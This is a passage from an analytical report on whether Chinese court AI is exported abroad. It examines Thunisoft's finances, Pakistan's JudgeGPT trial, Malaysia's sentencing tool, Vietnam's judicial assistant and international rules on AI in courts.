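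None of the Geedge systems that Global Voices describes is for courts. But Geedge had worked abroad for about five years before the leak, so a lack of public evidence does not rule out that a Chinese company has sold court software abroad. Such software would be harder to keep secret, because judges, clerks and lawyers would log in to it every day, while ordinary users never see the censorship equipment in a provider's data centre.

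### Following the money at a court vendor

A company that sells court software abroad should have foreign revenue. Thunisoft (华宇软件), a listed company in Beijing, sells software for hearings, document drafting and enforcement, and calls itself a main leader of China's legal technology market. Its annual report, *2024年年度报告* (2025), gives 2024 revenue of 1.629 billion yuan, 59.7% of it from legal technology.

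The report divides this revenue among seven regions, all in mainland China. The regional figures add up to the full 1,628,964,329.64 yuan, so none of it is reported as foreign revenue.

Thunisoft's audited accounts for 2025 do not divide revenue by region, but other entries suggest that it does little business abroad. All 19 subsidiaries in the accounts are in mainland China. The company describes its main customers as courts, procuratorates, education bureaus and schools. It recorded an exchange-rate gain of 1,451.57 yuan (roughly $200) in 2025, and no gain or loss in 2024. A company that regularly invoiced foreign courts in dollars would almost certainly have larger gains or losses.

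Some foreign sales could still be hard to detect in the accounts. If a Chinese contractor built a courthouse abroad and bought Thunisoft's courtroom system for it, Thunisoft would probably record a sale to a Chinese customer. A foreign contract priced in yuan would also produce no exchange gain. But a substantial export business would probably have left more evidence in two years of accounts.

Thunisoft lost money every year from 2022 to 2025, which gave it good reason to look for new markets. In its 2024 report, it looks for them within China, among prosecutors, police, corporate legal departments and the general public. Its customers include the legal department of Huawei, which builds networks abroad, but helping Huawei's lawyers manage documents is unrelated to selling software to foreign courts. China's software exports as a whole have been growing, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *Software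 enterprises in China accelerate global expansion* (2025), so Thunisoft's domestic focus is not typical of the entire industry.

These accounts cover one vendor and cannot rule out sales by others. iFlytek, which built the 206 system, also sells speech and translation technology, so even a figure for its foreign revenue would not show whether any of it came from courts. Alibaba and Tencent are even harder to assess from their accounts, because a court contract would be tiny beside their other business. For these companies, a tender notice or a contract would be much better evidence than an annual report.

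### Visitors, trainees and model cases

Contacts between Chinese and foreign courts are much easier to document than sales. On 21 September 2026, the day before an international rule-of-law forum opened in Shenzhen, forum guests toured the court that uses a language model to draft judgments. 百姓关注 does not identify the guests, so it is unclear how many were foreign judges. It also says that judicial and administrative bodies from 20 countries have come to study the system, and names Vietnam, Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil and Portugal.

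The same post praises Shenzhen's rules for judicial AI as a "China standard" that legal circles at home and abroad widely recognise. The post is promotional and mentions no foreign court that has adopted the rules or bought the system. Visitors may also come for different reasons. Singapore already has highly digitised courts and may want to compare them with China's. Vietnam would be a sensible place to look for a purchase, because it would have less to adapt than most countries. Its courts are also under Party leadership, and it too has a procuratorate that supervises legality.

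Another delegation, led by the registrar of the Astana International Financial Centre Court in Kazakhstan, visited a Beijing court in September 2025. China Daily's *Delegation of Kazakh court visits BFIPC* (2025) says the visitors praised the Beijing court's smart-court work and discussed AI in the legal system, but it reports no agreement or purchase. The visitors' court applies common-law rules in a special financial zone and is separate from Kazakhstan's ordinary courts. Kazakhstan was also Geedge's first foreign client, but that and the visit are weak evidence that its courts will adopt Chinese software.

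China Daily's *Judicial support for high-quality development of Belt and Road* (2023) describes a decade of closer exchanges between Chinese courts and Belt and Road countries, and a forum on judicial cooperation in Quanzhou in October 2023. The SPC also publishes model cases that it hopes will guide work on the initiative, and Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court Biweekly Developments* (2025) lists a fifth batch. These cases may spread Chinese ideas about commercial law, but they do not supply foreign courts with software.

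The largest recent offer concerns AI in general. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over the next five years. As Xinhua reported, he also announced centres for applying AI with six regional and international groups:

- the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN)
- the Arab League
- the African Union
- the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC)
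- the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation
- BRICS

The pledge does not mention courts. If 130 countries shared the places equally, each would get fewer than eight a year, and courts would have to compete for them with farming, health, education and every other use of AI. Xi made no promise about court software comparable to the one he made about weather. China will help 30 countries put its Mazu early-warning scheme into use, which gives outsiders a named product and a target they can check.

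Training can still lead to sales. An official who has seen Shenzhen's system may write a tender requiring the same functions, perhaps in terms that only Chinese companies can meet. Researchers could test this by comparing tenders from before and after a visit. They would also need to look at countries that sent no officials, because many courts are now buying AI tools whether or not their judges have visited Shenzhen.

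### Why cameras travel more easily

A camera that reads number plates in Chengdu needs fairly small changes to work in Quito. It has to recognise Ecuadorian plates and connect to an Ecuadorian vehicle register. The police can use most of its functions without any change in the law.

Every part of court software depends on the law it was written for. Chinese officials wrote the 206 system's evidence standards for Chinese criminal procedure, so a foreign buyer would have to replace nearly all of them. The sentencing program would need new ranges, new mitigating factors and a different order of calculation. Even translating the screens would require care, because legal terms such as the Chinese term for "arrest" often have no exact equivalent.

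Some tools also depend on how a court is organised. Jiangxi's platform alerts a court leader to sensitive cases, and the leader can question the judge about them. In a country that forbids such questions, nobody could lawfully receive the alerts. An authoritarian government might value this function more than any other, but it would have to change either its courts or the software to use it.

Similar-case searches need past judgments too. Shanghai's system, according to Wu and Lin, draws on a database of millions of cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that a small country has 400 digitised theft judgments and that its judges want cases that match on five features, such as the value stolen and whether the thief confessed. If each feature rules out half of the remaining cases, then:

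400 × (1/2)⁵ = 12.5

The search would leave about a dozen cases, and three or four judges might have decided most of them. The same search of 400,000 judgments would leave 12,500. A vendor can't make up the shortage with Chinese judgments, because they apply different law.

Sovereignty may be the hardest obstacle to exporting court software. The Geedge files show that the company's employees managed clients' systems from China and shared data on those clients' internet users with students at a Chinese research laboratory. Similar access to a court's system could expose the names of protected witnesses, company secrets and drafts of judgments. A government suing a Chinese builder over a collapsed bridge would not want another Chinese company to have access to the judge's draft. Many courts also control their own budgets and can refuse a system that the government would accept.

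These obstacles did not stop Geedge, which found governments willing to let a foreign company into their networks. A ruler who badly wanted to control judges might accept the same risk, but could also control them without software, by appointing loyal judges or dismissing independent ones.

The obstacles are also much lower for ordinary office tools, such as video hearings, speech transcription and electronic document delivery, because they contain few legal rules. Thunisoft already has more than 1,000 subscribers to its internet courtroom service, and it sells hosted courtrooms jointly with China Mobile. If Chinese court technology spreads, services like these will probably spread first. They would have little direct effect on a judge's discretion, although their recordings and logs could later feed a supervision platform.

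### Open-weight models

Some of these barriers are falling because courts can now build on open-weight LLMs, which are language models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Thunisoft itself uses one, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, in its legal consultation service, and its annual report describes how the company adapts an open-source base model for courts, prosecutors and other users.

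Thunisoft first trains the model further on material from the field, then fine-tunes it on examples of the tasks it should perform. It also uses distillation, in which a smaller model that is cheaper to run learns to imitate a larger one. Like Shenzhen's system, the finished product can look up the law in a database.

Another country could follow the same steps with its own law. The base model can already write in many languages, so a vendor no longer has to build that ability. Statutes can go into the database without anyone turning each article into a rule. Drafting needs fewer past judgments than similar-case searches do, because the model has already learned how to construct an argument. If the court runs everything on its own servers, no foreign company needs access to the files.

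Cost is still an obstacle, but a smaller one than it used to be. Thunisoft had recorded 58.2 million yuan (about $8 million) in development costs by the time it finished the main project for its legal model in 2025. That sum also covered platforms for labelling data, training models and building applications. A middle-income country could afford as much, while a poor one might prefer to share the work with its neighbours. China's planned regional centres could host this shared work, although nothing in Xi's announcement suggests that they will work on courts.

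Open-weight models do more to make court AI easier to build than to help Chinese court vendors. Thunisoft's main advantage is more than 20 years of experience with Chinese legal institutions, which would help it little in Brazil. A local company that knows Brazilian procedure could download the same model and probably build a better product. Officials advertise the hardware and software of Shenzhen's system as entirely Chinese-made, which might appeal to a government that fears American export controls but would also tie its courts to Chinese suppliers.

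If a court adapted a Chinese open-weight model, the model might avoid politically sensitive subjects or describe them in a slanted way, which could matter in a case about protest or defamation. It would not come with deviation alerts, evidence checklists or reports to court leaders unless someone built them. Researchers who search only for contracts with Chinese vendors would miss these cases, because a court can download a model without a tender or an invoice.

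## Court AI in Pakistan, Malaysia and other states, and who supplied it

Pakistan and Malaysia both use AI in their courts, and there is no public sign that either bought it from China. Pakistani trial judges can use a chatbot that academics in Europe built on an American language model. Malaysian judges can get sentencing recommendations from a program made by a firm that the Sarawak state government owns. Vietnam, whose courts resemble China's much more closely, also chose a domestic developer.

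The three countries have different political systems. Malaysia is a parliamentary democracy with a constitutional monarch, and its voters have removed a government. Pakistan also holds contested elections, though its army strongly influences who governs. Vietnam is an authoritarian one-party state ruled by its Communist Party.

| | Pakistan | Malaysia | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | JudgeGPT, a chatbot for research and drafting | AI Sentencing System | Virtual assistant for legal questions |
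| Builder | Three academics with the Federal Judicial Academy | Sarawak Information Systems with the judiciary | Viettel, a military-owned telecoms group |
| Funder | Unclear | Unclear, probably public money | Unclear |
| Cases | Civil and criminal cases in trial courts | At first drug possession and rape, later also causing hurt | Court work in general |
| Judge's duty | Verify references; no duty to follow | No duty to follow | No known duty to follow |
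| Known Chinese part | None | None | None |

### Pakistan's chatbot for trial judges

Pakistan's courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, 82% of them in the trial courts. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe building and testing JudgeGPT to help with this caseload. They work at the New Economic School in Russia, Imperial College London and ETH Zurich. They partnered with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah, then on the Supreme Court, supported the project.

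When a magistrate asks JudgeGPT, for example, whether a late report to the police weakens a theft case, it turns the question into search terms and looks through 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. It adds the ten best-matching passages, each about two pages long, to the question. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family then writes an answer with footnotes that link to the passages. The model has a standing instruction, which the magistrate cannot see or change, to cite only the cases it has received.

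The search matches keywords, so it may miss a judgment that makes the same point in different words. The collection suits the judges' work better than a general chatbot's training data does, because higher courts' decisions bind trial judges in Pakistan or at least carry great weight with them.

JudgeGPT does not calculate a sentence or alert a superior when a judge departs from earlier cases. The Supreme Court has told judges who use it to verify the references and keep humans in charge of decisions. But the platform stores every prompt, and the researchers read the logs to learn how judges used it. A court leader with the same access could see which judges asked for help and with what. Mehmood and colleagues mention punitive monitoring as a possible misuse of performance data.

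Pakistan's courts also depend on a foreign company for the model. Unlike DeepSeek, GPT-4 is not open-weight, so a court can't run it on its own computers. A judge who pastes a witness statement into GPT-4 sends it outside the court, which is the same kind of risk that a Chinese supplier would create.

### How the trial worked

The trial covered 1,559 judges from 118 districts, about half of all trial judges in Pakistan. All of them had volunteered. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

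| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The control group took a course so that the researchers could separate the effect of the tool from the effect of taking part in a programme. The first group was so large because demand was high and the academy wanted more judges to get the targeted training. This training consisted of six evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with assignments to practise research, summarising and drafting. It also taught judges to check the model's sources and watch for invented citations.

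Judges who took the targeted course used the system far more than those who took the generic one. They logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts, compared with about ten logins and 25 prompts. A court that provides accounts without training can therefore expect most of them to go unused.

The trained judges used the chatbot more often to improve and summarise text, and asked fewer open questions unconnected to a particular law or precedent. The course had warned that such questions were especially likely to produce invented answers. About three months after the course, 55% of judges in the control group called themselves frequent users of generative AI, and the share among trained judges was roughly 13 percentage points higher. Many control judges were evidently using other chatbots by then, so the survey questions compared JudgeGPT with whatever judges had found for themselves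 rather than with working without AI.

### More cases closed, but how many more?

The main result is that districts with more trained judges closed more cases. Pakistan publishes the number of closed cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers could not simply compare the three groups. Instead they calculated what share of each district's judges had received JudgeGPT and the targeted training in March 2024. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how the number of closed cases changed in districts with high and low shares:

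extra cases closed in 2024 = 9,239 × share of judges trained

In the median district, about 20% of judges had taken the course, which implies about 1,848 extra closed cases (9,239 × 0.20), or 6.3% of the 29,200 an average district closes in a year. Closures of both civil and criminal cases seem to have risen. Trained judges did not report longer hours or a heavier workload, so harder work is unlikely to explain the increase.

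This result is less secure than one would expect from a randomised trial. The control group had no role in it, because those judges took their course only in early 2025. Chance influenced which volunteers were trained first, but the share of trained judges in a district also depended on how many had volunteered. A district with many ambitious judges might have sped up in 2024 even without the training. The researchers found no significant link between the share of trained judges and the districts' earlier characteristics, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

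The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with how little judges used the tool. If the formula held for a district where every judge had the training, closures would rise by about 32%. The judges in the trial decided 115 cases a month on average, so each would have to close about 36 more a month. Judges with the targeted training sent only about 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, or 22 a month, so each prompt would have to produce more than one and a half extra closed cases.

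That could happen if judges used the chatbot to write standard orders and then reused them many times, but part of the rise more likely had other causes. The formula leaves out another 492 judges who took the targeted course in September and October 2024, although their cases are in the totals. The course may also have made judges better organised, regardless of how they used JudgeGPT. A modest gain seems credible, but 6.3% is probably too high an estimate for the chatbot alone.

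Before the trial, the researchers registered the outcomes they would measure. These did not include the number of closed cases, although the plan named faster case disposal as an aim. The researchers explain that they added this outcome later because the administrative data was not available earlier. That is a legitimate reason, but the addition makes a replication more valuable, particularly because the people who built the tool also evaluated it.

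Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saves the courts $38.50 for every dollar spent on it. They base this on what the courts would have to pay additional judges to close the extra cases. The courts would save this money only if they would otherwise have hired those judges, and the figure depends entirely on the estimate of extra cases.

### Whether the judgments got worse

More appeals could be a sign that faster judging had led to worse decisions. On average, parties filed about 19 appeals for every 1,000 cases closed. In districts with more trained judges, the rate fell by less than 1%, which may be due to chance. The data do not yet show how often higher courts overturned these decisions, because appeals in Pakistan can take years.

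The researchers also collected roughly 4,000 opinions that judges had written before and after the course. A GPT model compared pairs of opinions by the same judge, with no indication of which came later. It picked the later opinion as better in 59% of pairs from judges with targeted training, compared with 42% in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample, and their combined assessment agreed with the model's choice 70.6% of the time, close to the 73% rate at which they agreed with each other.

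But a GPT model may score prose higher if a GPT model helped to write it. The lawyers' check only partly addresses this worry, because lawyers may also mistake fluent writing for good reasoning. Judges also submitted the opinions themselves as part of their coursework, and may have picked their best. The tests found no clear change in length, readability or the number of legal arguments, and no sign of more biased language about women or religion.

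The effect of AI access without targeted training is uncertain. According to an appendix, access alone may lower the quality of opinions, whereas in the main results the estimate for judges with access alone is positive but imprecise. The trial had only 180 judges, so it could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

In nearly 60% of the prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a procedure. In about a fifth, they had already decided the outcome and asked the model to write or edit something, which is how Shenzhen's system is meant to work. In the remaining fifth, they asked the model to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input from them.

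Nobody knows how many of these answers ended up in a judgment. The trial did not measure whether judges with JudgeGPT convicted more defendants, passed longer sentences or granted bail less often. To find out, researchers would need the outcomes of each judge's cases instead of district totals. Even so, Pakistan has allowed a much more thorough test of its court AI than anyone seems to have published on China's.

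### What Pakistan and China have agreed

During the JudgeGPT trial, Pakistan's Supreme Court was building ties with China's. The two courts signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of shared intentions that normally doesn't oblige either side to buy anything. Chief Justice Yahya Afridi and the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, signed it, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *SCP signs MoU with People's Court of China*. The agency reported the signing on 23 October 2025, but the Pakistani court later dated it to August.

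AI is the first subject on the memorandum's list, which also includes cybercrime, climate change, trade law and commercial disputes. The courts agreed to exchange visits, hold training programmes and seminars, share important judgments and do joint research. The published summary mentions no software, supplier or budget.

Pakistani judges have since taken legal courses in Shanghai and Beijing, according to an April 2026 Supreme Court statement carried in the Associated Press of Pakistan's *SC strengthens judicial cooperation with China through sustained engagement, institutional partnership*. The court deliberately sends judges from remote districts, including one from Gwadar, the port at the centre of many Chinese investments in Pakistan. In November 2026 the Chief Justice met another 25 judicial officers about to leave for training in China, Daily Pakistan reported.

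Much of this contact has little to do with AI. In June 2026 the SPC ran a five-day workshop in Hangzhou on climate litigation for judges from several countries, and a Pakistani Supreme Court judge attended (Press Information Department, *Supreme Court of Pakistan Contributes to Global Dialogue on Climate Litigation*, 2026).

In the visit to China most relevant to software, Justice Muhammad Ali Mazhar led a group of IT officers from Pakistan's Supreme Court from 26 to 30 July 2026, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *SC delegation concludes working visit to China* (2026). Mazhar chairs the National Judicial Automation Committee, where Justice Shah had a leading role when Pakistan began to prepare AI tools for judges. If Pakistan were to buy a Chinese system, this committee would be a likely place for the idea to start.

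The Pakistani outlet Express News reported that the visitors met senior officials of the Supreme People's Court (SPC) and saw demonstrations of AI, electronic filing and case management. They toured a "digital court laboratory", the Beijing Internet Court and the service hall of a district court. They also met officials of a publishing house and a digital technology company whose name appears to be Faxin in the Urdu report. The SPC's language model is also called Faxin, so the Pakistani officials probably met potential suppliers of a Chinese court model, though the report mentions no purchase.

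Salahuddin (2026) interviewed Kashif Javed, a law professor in Lahore, for *Pakistan-China judicial cooperation opens path for AI-driven court reforms*. Javed thinks Shanghai's 206 system could work in Pakistan as a neutral, court-appointed tool. It would process the evidence before trial and point out contradictions, and could shorten cross-examination. He would not let software investigate facts or decide whether a witness is credible.

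This would require a very different program from Shanghai's, which defence lawyers cannot use. Under the adversarial procedure Pakistan inherited from British rule, each side presents its own case and tests the other's. A tool that only prosecutors and judges could consult would give the prosecution an advantage that this procedure is supposed to prevent. Javed accepts this and insists that any AI support both parties equally.

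Office tools would fit more easily. Javed suggests automatic scheduling and transcription. Syed Abdullah Anwer, an advocate who also spoke to Salahuddin, proposes case tracking and tamper-resistant records of evidence for land disputes. iFlytek has put its speech recognition software into more than 4,200 Chinese courtrooms and claims the software can shorten trials by nearly 30%. Pakistani courts would need software that works in their own languages.

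Pakistan's judges are also learning from countries other than China. Kamboyo (2026), in *Judicial diplomacy*, lists similar agreements with top courts in South Korea, Azerbaijan and Türkiye, and says Russia, Malaysia and Singapore may follow. A technical team from Pakistan's Supreme Court spent a week in Ankara in July 2025, a year before the Beijing visit, according to The Express Tribune's *SC team leaves for Turkiye* (2025). Kamboyo supports these exchanges but warns they may become ceremonial unless officers start pilot projects when they return and someone measures the results.

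Pakistan's Supreme Court has turned to a Pakistani agency for software, signing a memorandum with the National Information Technology Board in September 2026 that covers software development, cybersecurity and infrastructure, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *SC, NITB sign MoU to advance digital transformation, cybersecurity*. The board could still buy from a Chinese company or build on a Chinese open-weight model. So far, cooperation with China has produced a signed text, courses, visits and proposals, but no publicly confirmed court system.

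### Malaysia's sentencing tool

Malaysia's tool recommends punishments, which brings it closer to the most controversial Chinese systems. It began in Sabah and Sarawak, two states on the island of Borneo that have their own chief judge. The judiciary developed it with Sarawak Information Systems, using data from the courts' electronic case files, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026). SoyaCincau's *AI is already being tested in Malaysian courts* (2022) describes the company as a state government firm.

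A magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, first used the program in February 2020, in drug cases. At the time, it covered drug possession under section 12(2) of the Dangerous Drugs Act and rape under section 376 of the Penal Code, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020). The pairing is surprising because past sentences are a more useful guide in drug possession cases, which are numerous and fairly similar, than in rape cases, which differ in ways that a form can hardly capture.

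The judge enters facts about the offender and the offence, including the quantity of drugs, into the program. Its algorithm looks for patterns in the sentences that courts in Sabah and Sarawak have passed in comparable cases. The program then recommends a sentence or a range, and the judge decides whether to use it. Public descriptions don't include the weight given to each fact.

Some of the facts the sentencing tool uses are hard to defend as grounds for punishment. GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing with the help*, which quotes the senior judge Abang Iskandar, lists employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals as inputs. An acquittal means the court did not find the person guilty, so it should have no bearing on a later sentence. The Oxford Institute's list for the version on the Malaysian mainland replaces acquittals with previous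 convictions, which courts everywhere take into account, but it still includes nationality, marital status and occupation.

If judges have given unmarried foreign labourers longer sentences, the Malaysian program could present that habit as normal practice. Removing nationality from the form would only partly help, because occupation may reveal much the same thing. On this point, the program seems more questionable than China's Little Judge Bao, whose maker says it leaves out gender and social status.

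### How judges and defence lawyers responded

Senior judges supported the tool but limited its role. Free Malaysia Today's *Courts go high-tech with AI to ensure consistency in sentencing* (2020) quotes the Chief Justice, Tengku Maimun Tuan Mat, as saying that courts "cannot rely 100% on technology". Abang Iskandar said the program had saved the courts time, but pointed out that its questions might not cover what makes a case unusual. Malaysia told the United Nations human rights office that the system was a "non-binding guideline for judges".

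In at least three reported cases, a court disclosed the recommendation:

| Case | Offence | Recommendation | First sentence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Denis* (2020) | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced without explanation |
| *Adrian Kheung* (2021) | Causing hurt | Fine of 800–1,000 ringgit | Fine of 1,800 ringgit | None reported |
| *Sukerdi* (2025) | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

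These cases confirm that Malaysian judges can ignore the program. The magistrate in *Denis* explained that the higher sentence was meant to deter others. But three cases are weak evidence of what judges ordinarily do. A judge who accepts the recommendation has no reason to mention it, so such cases are less likely to appear in the law reports.

The program recommended ten months for both men in the two drug cases, although one had seven times as much methamphetamine as the other. A previous conviction in the *Denis* case, for example, may explain this, or the difference between two tiny amounts may not matter much. A defendant who can't see the comparison cases has no way to find out the reason.

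Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer with nearly two decades of experience, was surprised when a court in Sabah, Malaysia, used an AI tool to help sentence a client. Chandran reported his objections in April 2022 in *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*. Ismail said that there had been no proper consultation, that the Criminal Procedure Code did not provide for AI, and that he considered its use unconstitutional. Other lawyers objected to the tool's narrow data and the loss of judicial discretion.

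The constitutional objection seems weak as long as judges are free to disregard the recommendation, since they also consult books and colleagues that the code does not mention. The complaint about consultation is stronger, because lawyers can't contest a recommendation without knowing how the program arrived at it. Sukerdi appealed on the ground that the recommended sentence was excessive. The High Court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the right legal principles, which it could decide without examining the program.

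The narrow data became a bigger problem when the tool spread. In July 2021 the federal court registry announced that magistrates' and sessions courts on the peninsula, where most Malaysians live, would adopt it in stages. The program there still used sentences from Sabah and Sarawak, on Borneo. If magistrates on Borneo usually gave ten months for a minor drug offence and those in Kuala Lumpur gave seven, for example, the tool would show ten months as normal in Kuala Lumpur. Following it would make sentences more uniform, but only because magistrates in one region had adopted the habits of another.

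The nationwide trial was due to end in April 2022. By July 2026 the Oxford Institute described the use of AI in Malaysian criminal justice as nationwide, but also wrote that courts in "several states" had begun using the sentencing tools, so it is unclear how many judges use them regularly. The government is preparing a general AI law, but Malaysia has no specific rules for AI in criminal proceedings and does not require judges to take AI training.

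The judiciary has also considered using the program in injury claims. The New Sarawak Tribune reported an official's example, in which the program would suggest a range of compensation for a plaintiff who had lost a limb. This might be a better use than sentencing, because courts already try to award similar sums for similar injuries, and nobody would go to prison because of a mistake in the data.

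### A one-party state with its own supplier

Vietnam's courts closely resemble China's, so Vietnam is the strongest test of the idea that authoritarian states get their court technology from China.

Vietnam's top court worked with Viettel, a telecoms group owned by the country's defence ministry, on a virtual assistant for judges. The assistant answers legal questions and finds statutes and earlier judgments, so it is closer to the Faxin database than to Shanghai's sentencing program. Viettel's ownership raises doubts about judicial independence, because the armed forces may have an interest in some cases and the company may be able to see what judges look up. It is unclear whether the assistant contains any foreign components, such as an open-weight model.

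Kazakhstan is weaker evidence for the same pattern. It bought Geedge's censorship equipment but is not known to have bought Chinese court software. A government may trust a Chinese company to filter its internet and still prefer to keep judges' files within the country.

### Suppliers and imitation

The contrast between police and courts is clearest in Malaysia. In 2018 an auxiliary police force announced that it would add facial recognition from YITU, a Chinese company, to officers' body cameras. A year later, authorities in Penang upgraded more than 1,000 street cameras with technology from IBM, an American company. The courts later got their sentencing tool from a firm in Sarawak rather than a Chinese supplier.

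Malaysia may have borrowed the idea from China without buying anything. Shanghai began testing its 206 system in 2017, almost three years before Malaysia began using its tool. But Sabah and Sarawak had been digitising their courts since 2007, according to the Chief Justice, and Malaysia began introducing its electronic court system in 2009, four years before China's smart-court programme started. Malaysia therefore already had the data and a local builder when AI sentencing became fashionable. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) describes Malaysia's tools as pioneering in the region, and no public document credits a Chinese model.

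Similar tools have also appeared where a Chinese supplier is very unlikely. *Digitalising Courts in Asia* (de Souza and Wellhausen, 2025) includes a chapter on Taiwan, which has had several generations of sentencing software. A recent version finds judgments that match the factors a user selects, much like a Chinese similar-case search, and shows the average and range of their sentences.

Pakistan is more likely to copy Chinese court technology in the future than to have copied it already. JudgeGPT shows no visible Chinese influence, and it was already being tested when the two countries' top courts signed their memorandum. Officials saw Chinese case management in detail later, during the Beijing visit. If a Pakistani tender now included automatic risk flags on new cases or alerts to senior judges, that would be a reason to suspect Chinese influence, even if a local company won the contract.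 Electronic filing would not be, because the same officials could have seen it in Türkiye.

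## International rules on AI in courts and state punishment

Few international rules cover court software, and the same ones apply whether a government gets it from a local firm, a foreign university or a Chinese company. States have an older treaty on fair trials, a general convention on AI, voluntary guidance from the United Nations and, in Europe, the EU AI Act. China's Supreme People's Court (SPC) issued its own Opinions on judicial AI in December 2022. The Opinions are as strict as any of the other texts on who decides a case. They differ most from the others on what the defence may learn and who monitors the judge.

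### Which rules bind whom

Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, guarantees a fair hearing by a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. The Covenant binds states that have ratified it, which include Pakistan and Vietnam but not Malaysia. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. As a signatory, China must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but this is a much weaker duty than obeying Article 14.

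The Covenant doesn't mention AI, but *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report to the UN General Assembly, applies the Covenant to court software. Margaret Satterthwaite is the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an independent expert whose recommendations no state has to follow. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published guidelines for courts in 2025 that are also voluntary. According to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*, they aim to make courts more efficient and accessible without undermining human judgement, fairness or fundamental rights.

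The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, has produced the first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention. Its parties must act to keep AI from undermining judicial independence and access to justice. The treaty had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced. They include Canada and Japan but not China. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. By the end of June, the Dutch government's treaty database listed only one ratification, by the EU, in *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needed at least four more ratifications, including three by members.

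The EU AI Act is already law, but its main rules for court software don't apply yet. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps a judge research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The obligations for such systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to a Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were not ready, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

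If iFlytek sold Shanghai's 206 system to a court in the EU, most of its main functions would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act. The high-risk category includes tools that evaluate evidence in criminal investigations and tools that help judges apply the law. It also includes software that monitors and evaluates people at work, which might cover alerts that a judge's ruling deviates from those in similar cases. The buyer would not have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027.

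### The "assist only" rule

The Supreme People's Court states in Article 5 of the Opinions that AI may not replace a judge's ruling, however advanced the technology becomes, and that the people who decide a case are responsible for it. The Covenant contains no explicit rule like this. Satterthwaite interprets the right to an independent tribunal as including access to a human judge. *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human") likewise argues that Article 14 of the Covenant implies such a right and that states should make it explicit.

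In March 2026, Zhang Jun restated to the legislature the rule that AI only assists, and added that courts must develop AI for trials steadily and prudently, as Caixin reported. The speech signaled to lower courts what the SPC expects, but gave defendants no new right and set no penalty for courts that rely on AI too much. The rule had not changed since 2022, but by then courts had new tools, including a language model that drafted the reasons for judgments in Shenzhen.

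Satterthwaite thinks it is extremely difficult to separate tools that only assist a judge from those that interfere in the decision. Even a program that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning. Asking the judge to check everything only partly solves the problem, because a thorough check can mean repeating the software's work and losing the time it saved. A judge in Shenzhen who closes 744 cases a year won't often have time for that.

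Article 5 also reserves the power to judge to "trial organisations" (审判组织). In Chinese law this term covers single judges, panels and the adjudication committee, on which court leaders sit. This keeps the decision with people, but a court can still obey the rule when the committee overrules the judge who heard the case, even if the committee's members did not see the witnesses.

### What the parties learn

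Article 6 of the Opinions requires judicial AI to be explainable, testable and verifiable. It provides for "relevant responsible entities" (相关责任主体) to examine the systems through assessment and registration, but doesn't mention defendants or their lawyers. The Blavatnik School of Government notes that the Opinions leave open whether a court must tell the parties it has used AI. Users may refuse AI help, but a defendant is not the user when a prosecutor consults a sentencing program. The Opinions also don't regulate prosecutors' use of such programs before trial, because the SPC addressed the Opinions to courts.

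Lawyers face stricter demands in at least one Chinese court. In 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court ruled in a civil case that lawyers must fully disclose their use of AI, and then issued trial guidelines for everyone taking part in litigation. Disclosure makes sense for lawyers because a chatbot may invent a case, and for judges because their software can make the same mistake with more serious consequences.

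Foreign guests raised this at a seminar that the SPC organised in Shanghai on 9 September 2026. Huang Meiling, of an intergovernmental institute that works on unifying private law, praised Chinese courts' progress with AI. According to China Daily's *Experts stress key role of AI in judicial field* (2026), Huang added that parties should know what role AI played in their case and be able to challenge unreliable results. The seminar was about international commercial disputes, in which both sides can usually pay for good lawyers. Criminal defendants need this information more, and their lawyers still cannot use the 206 system.

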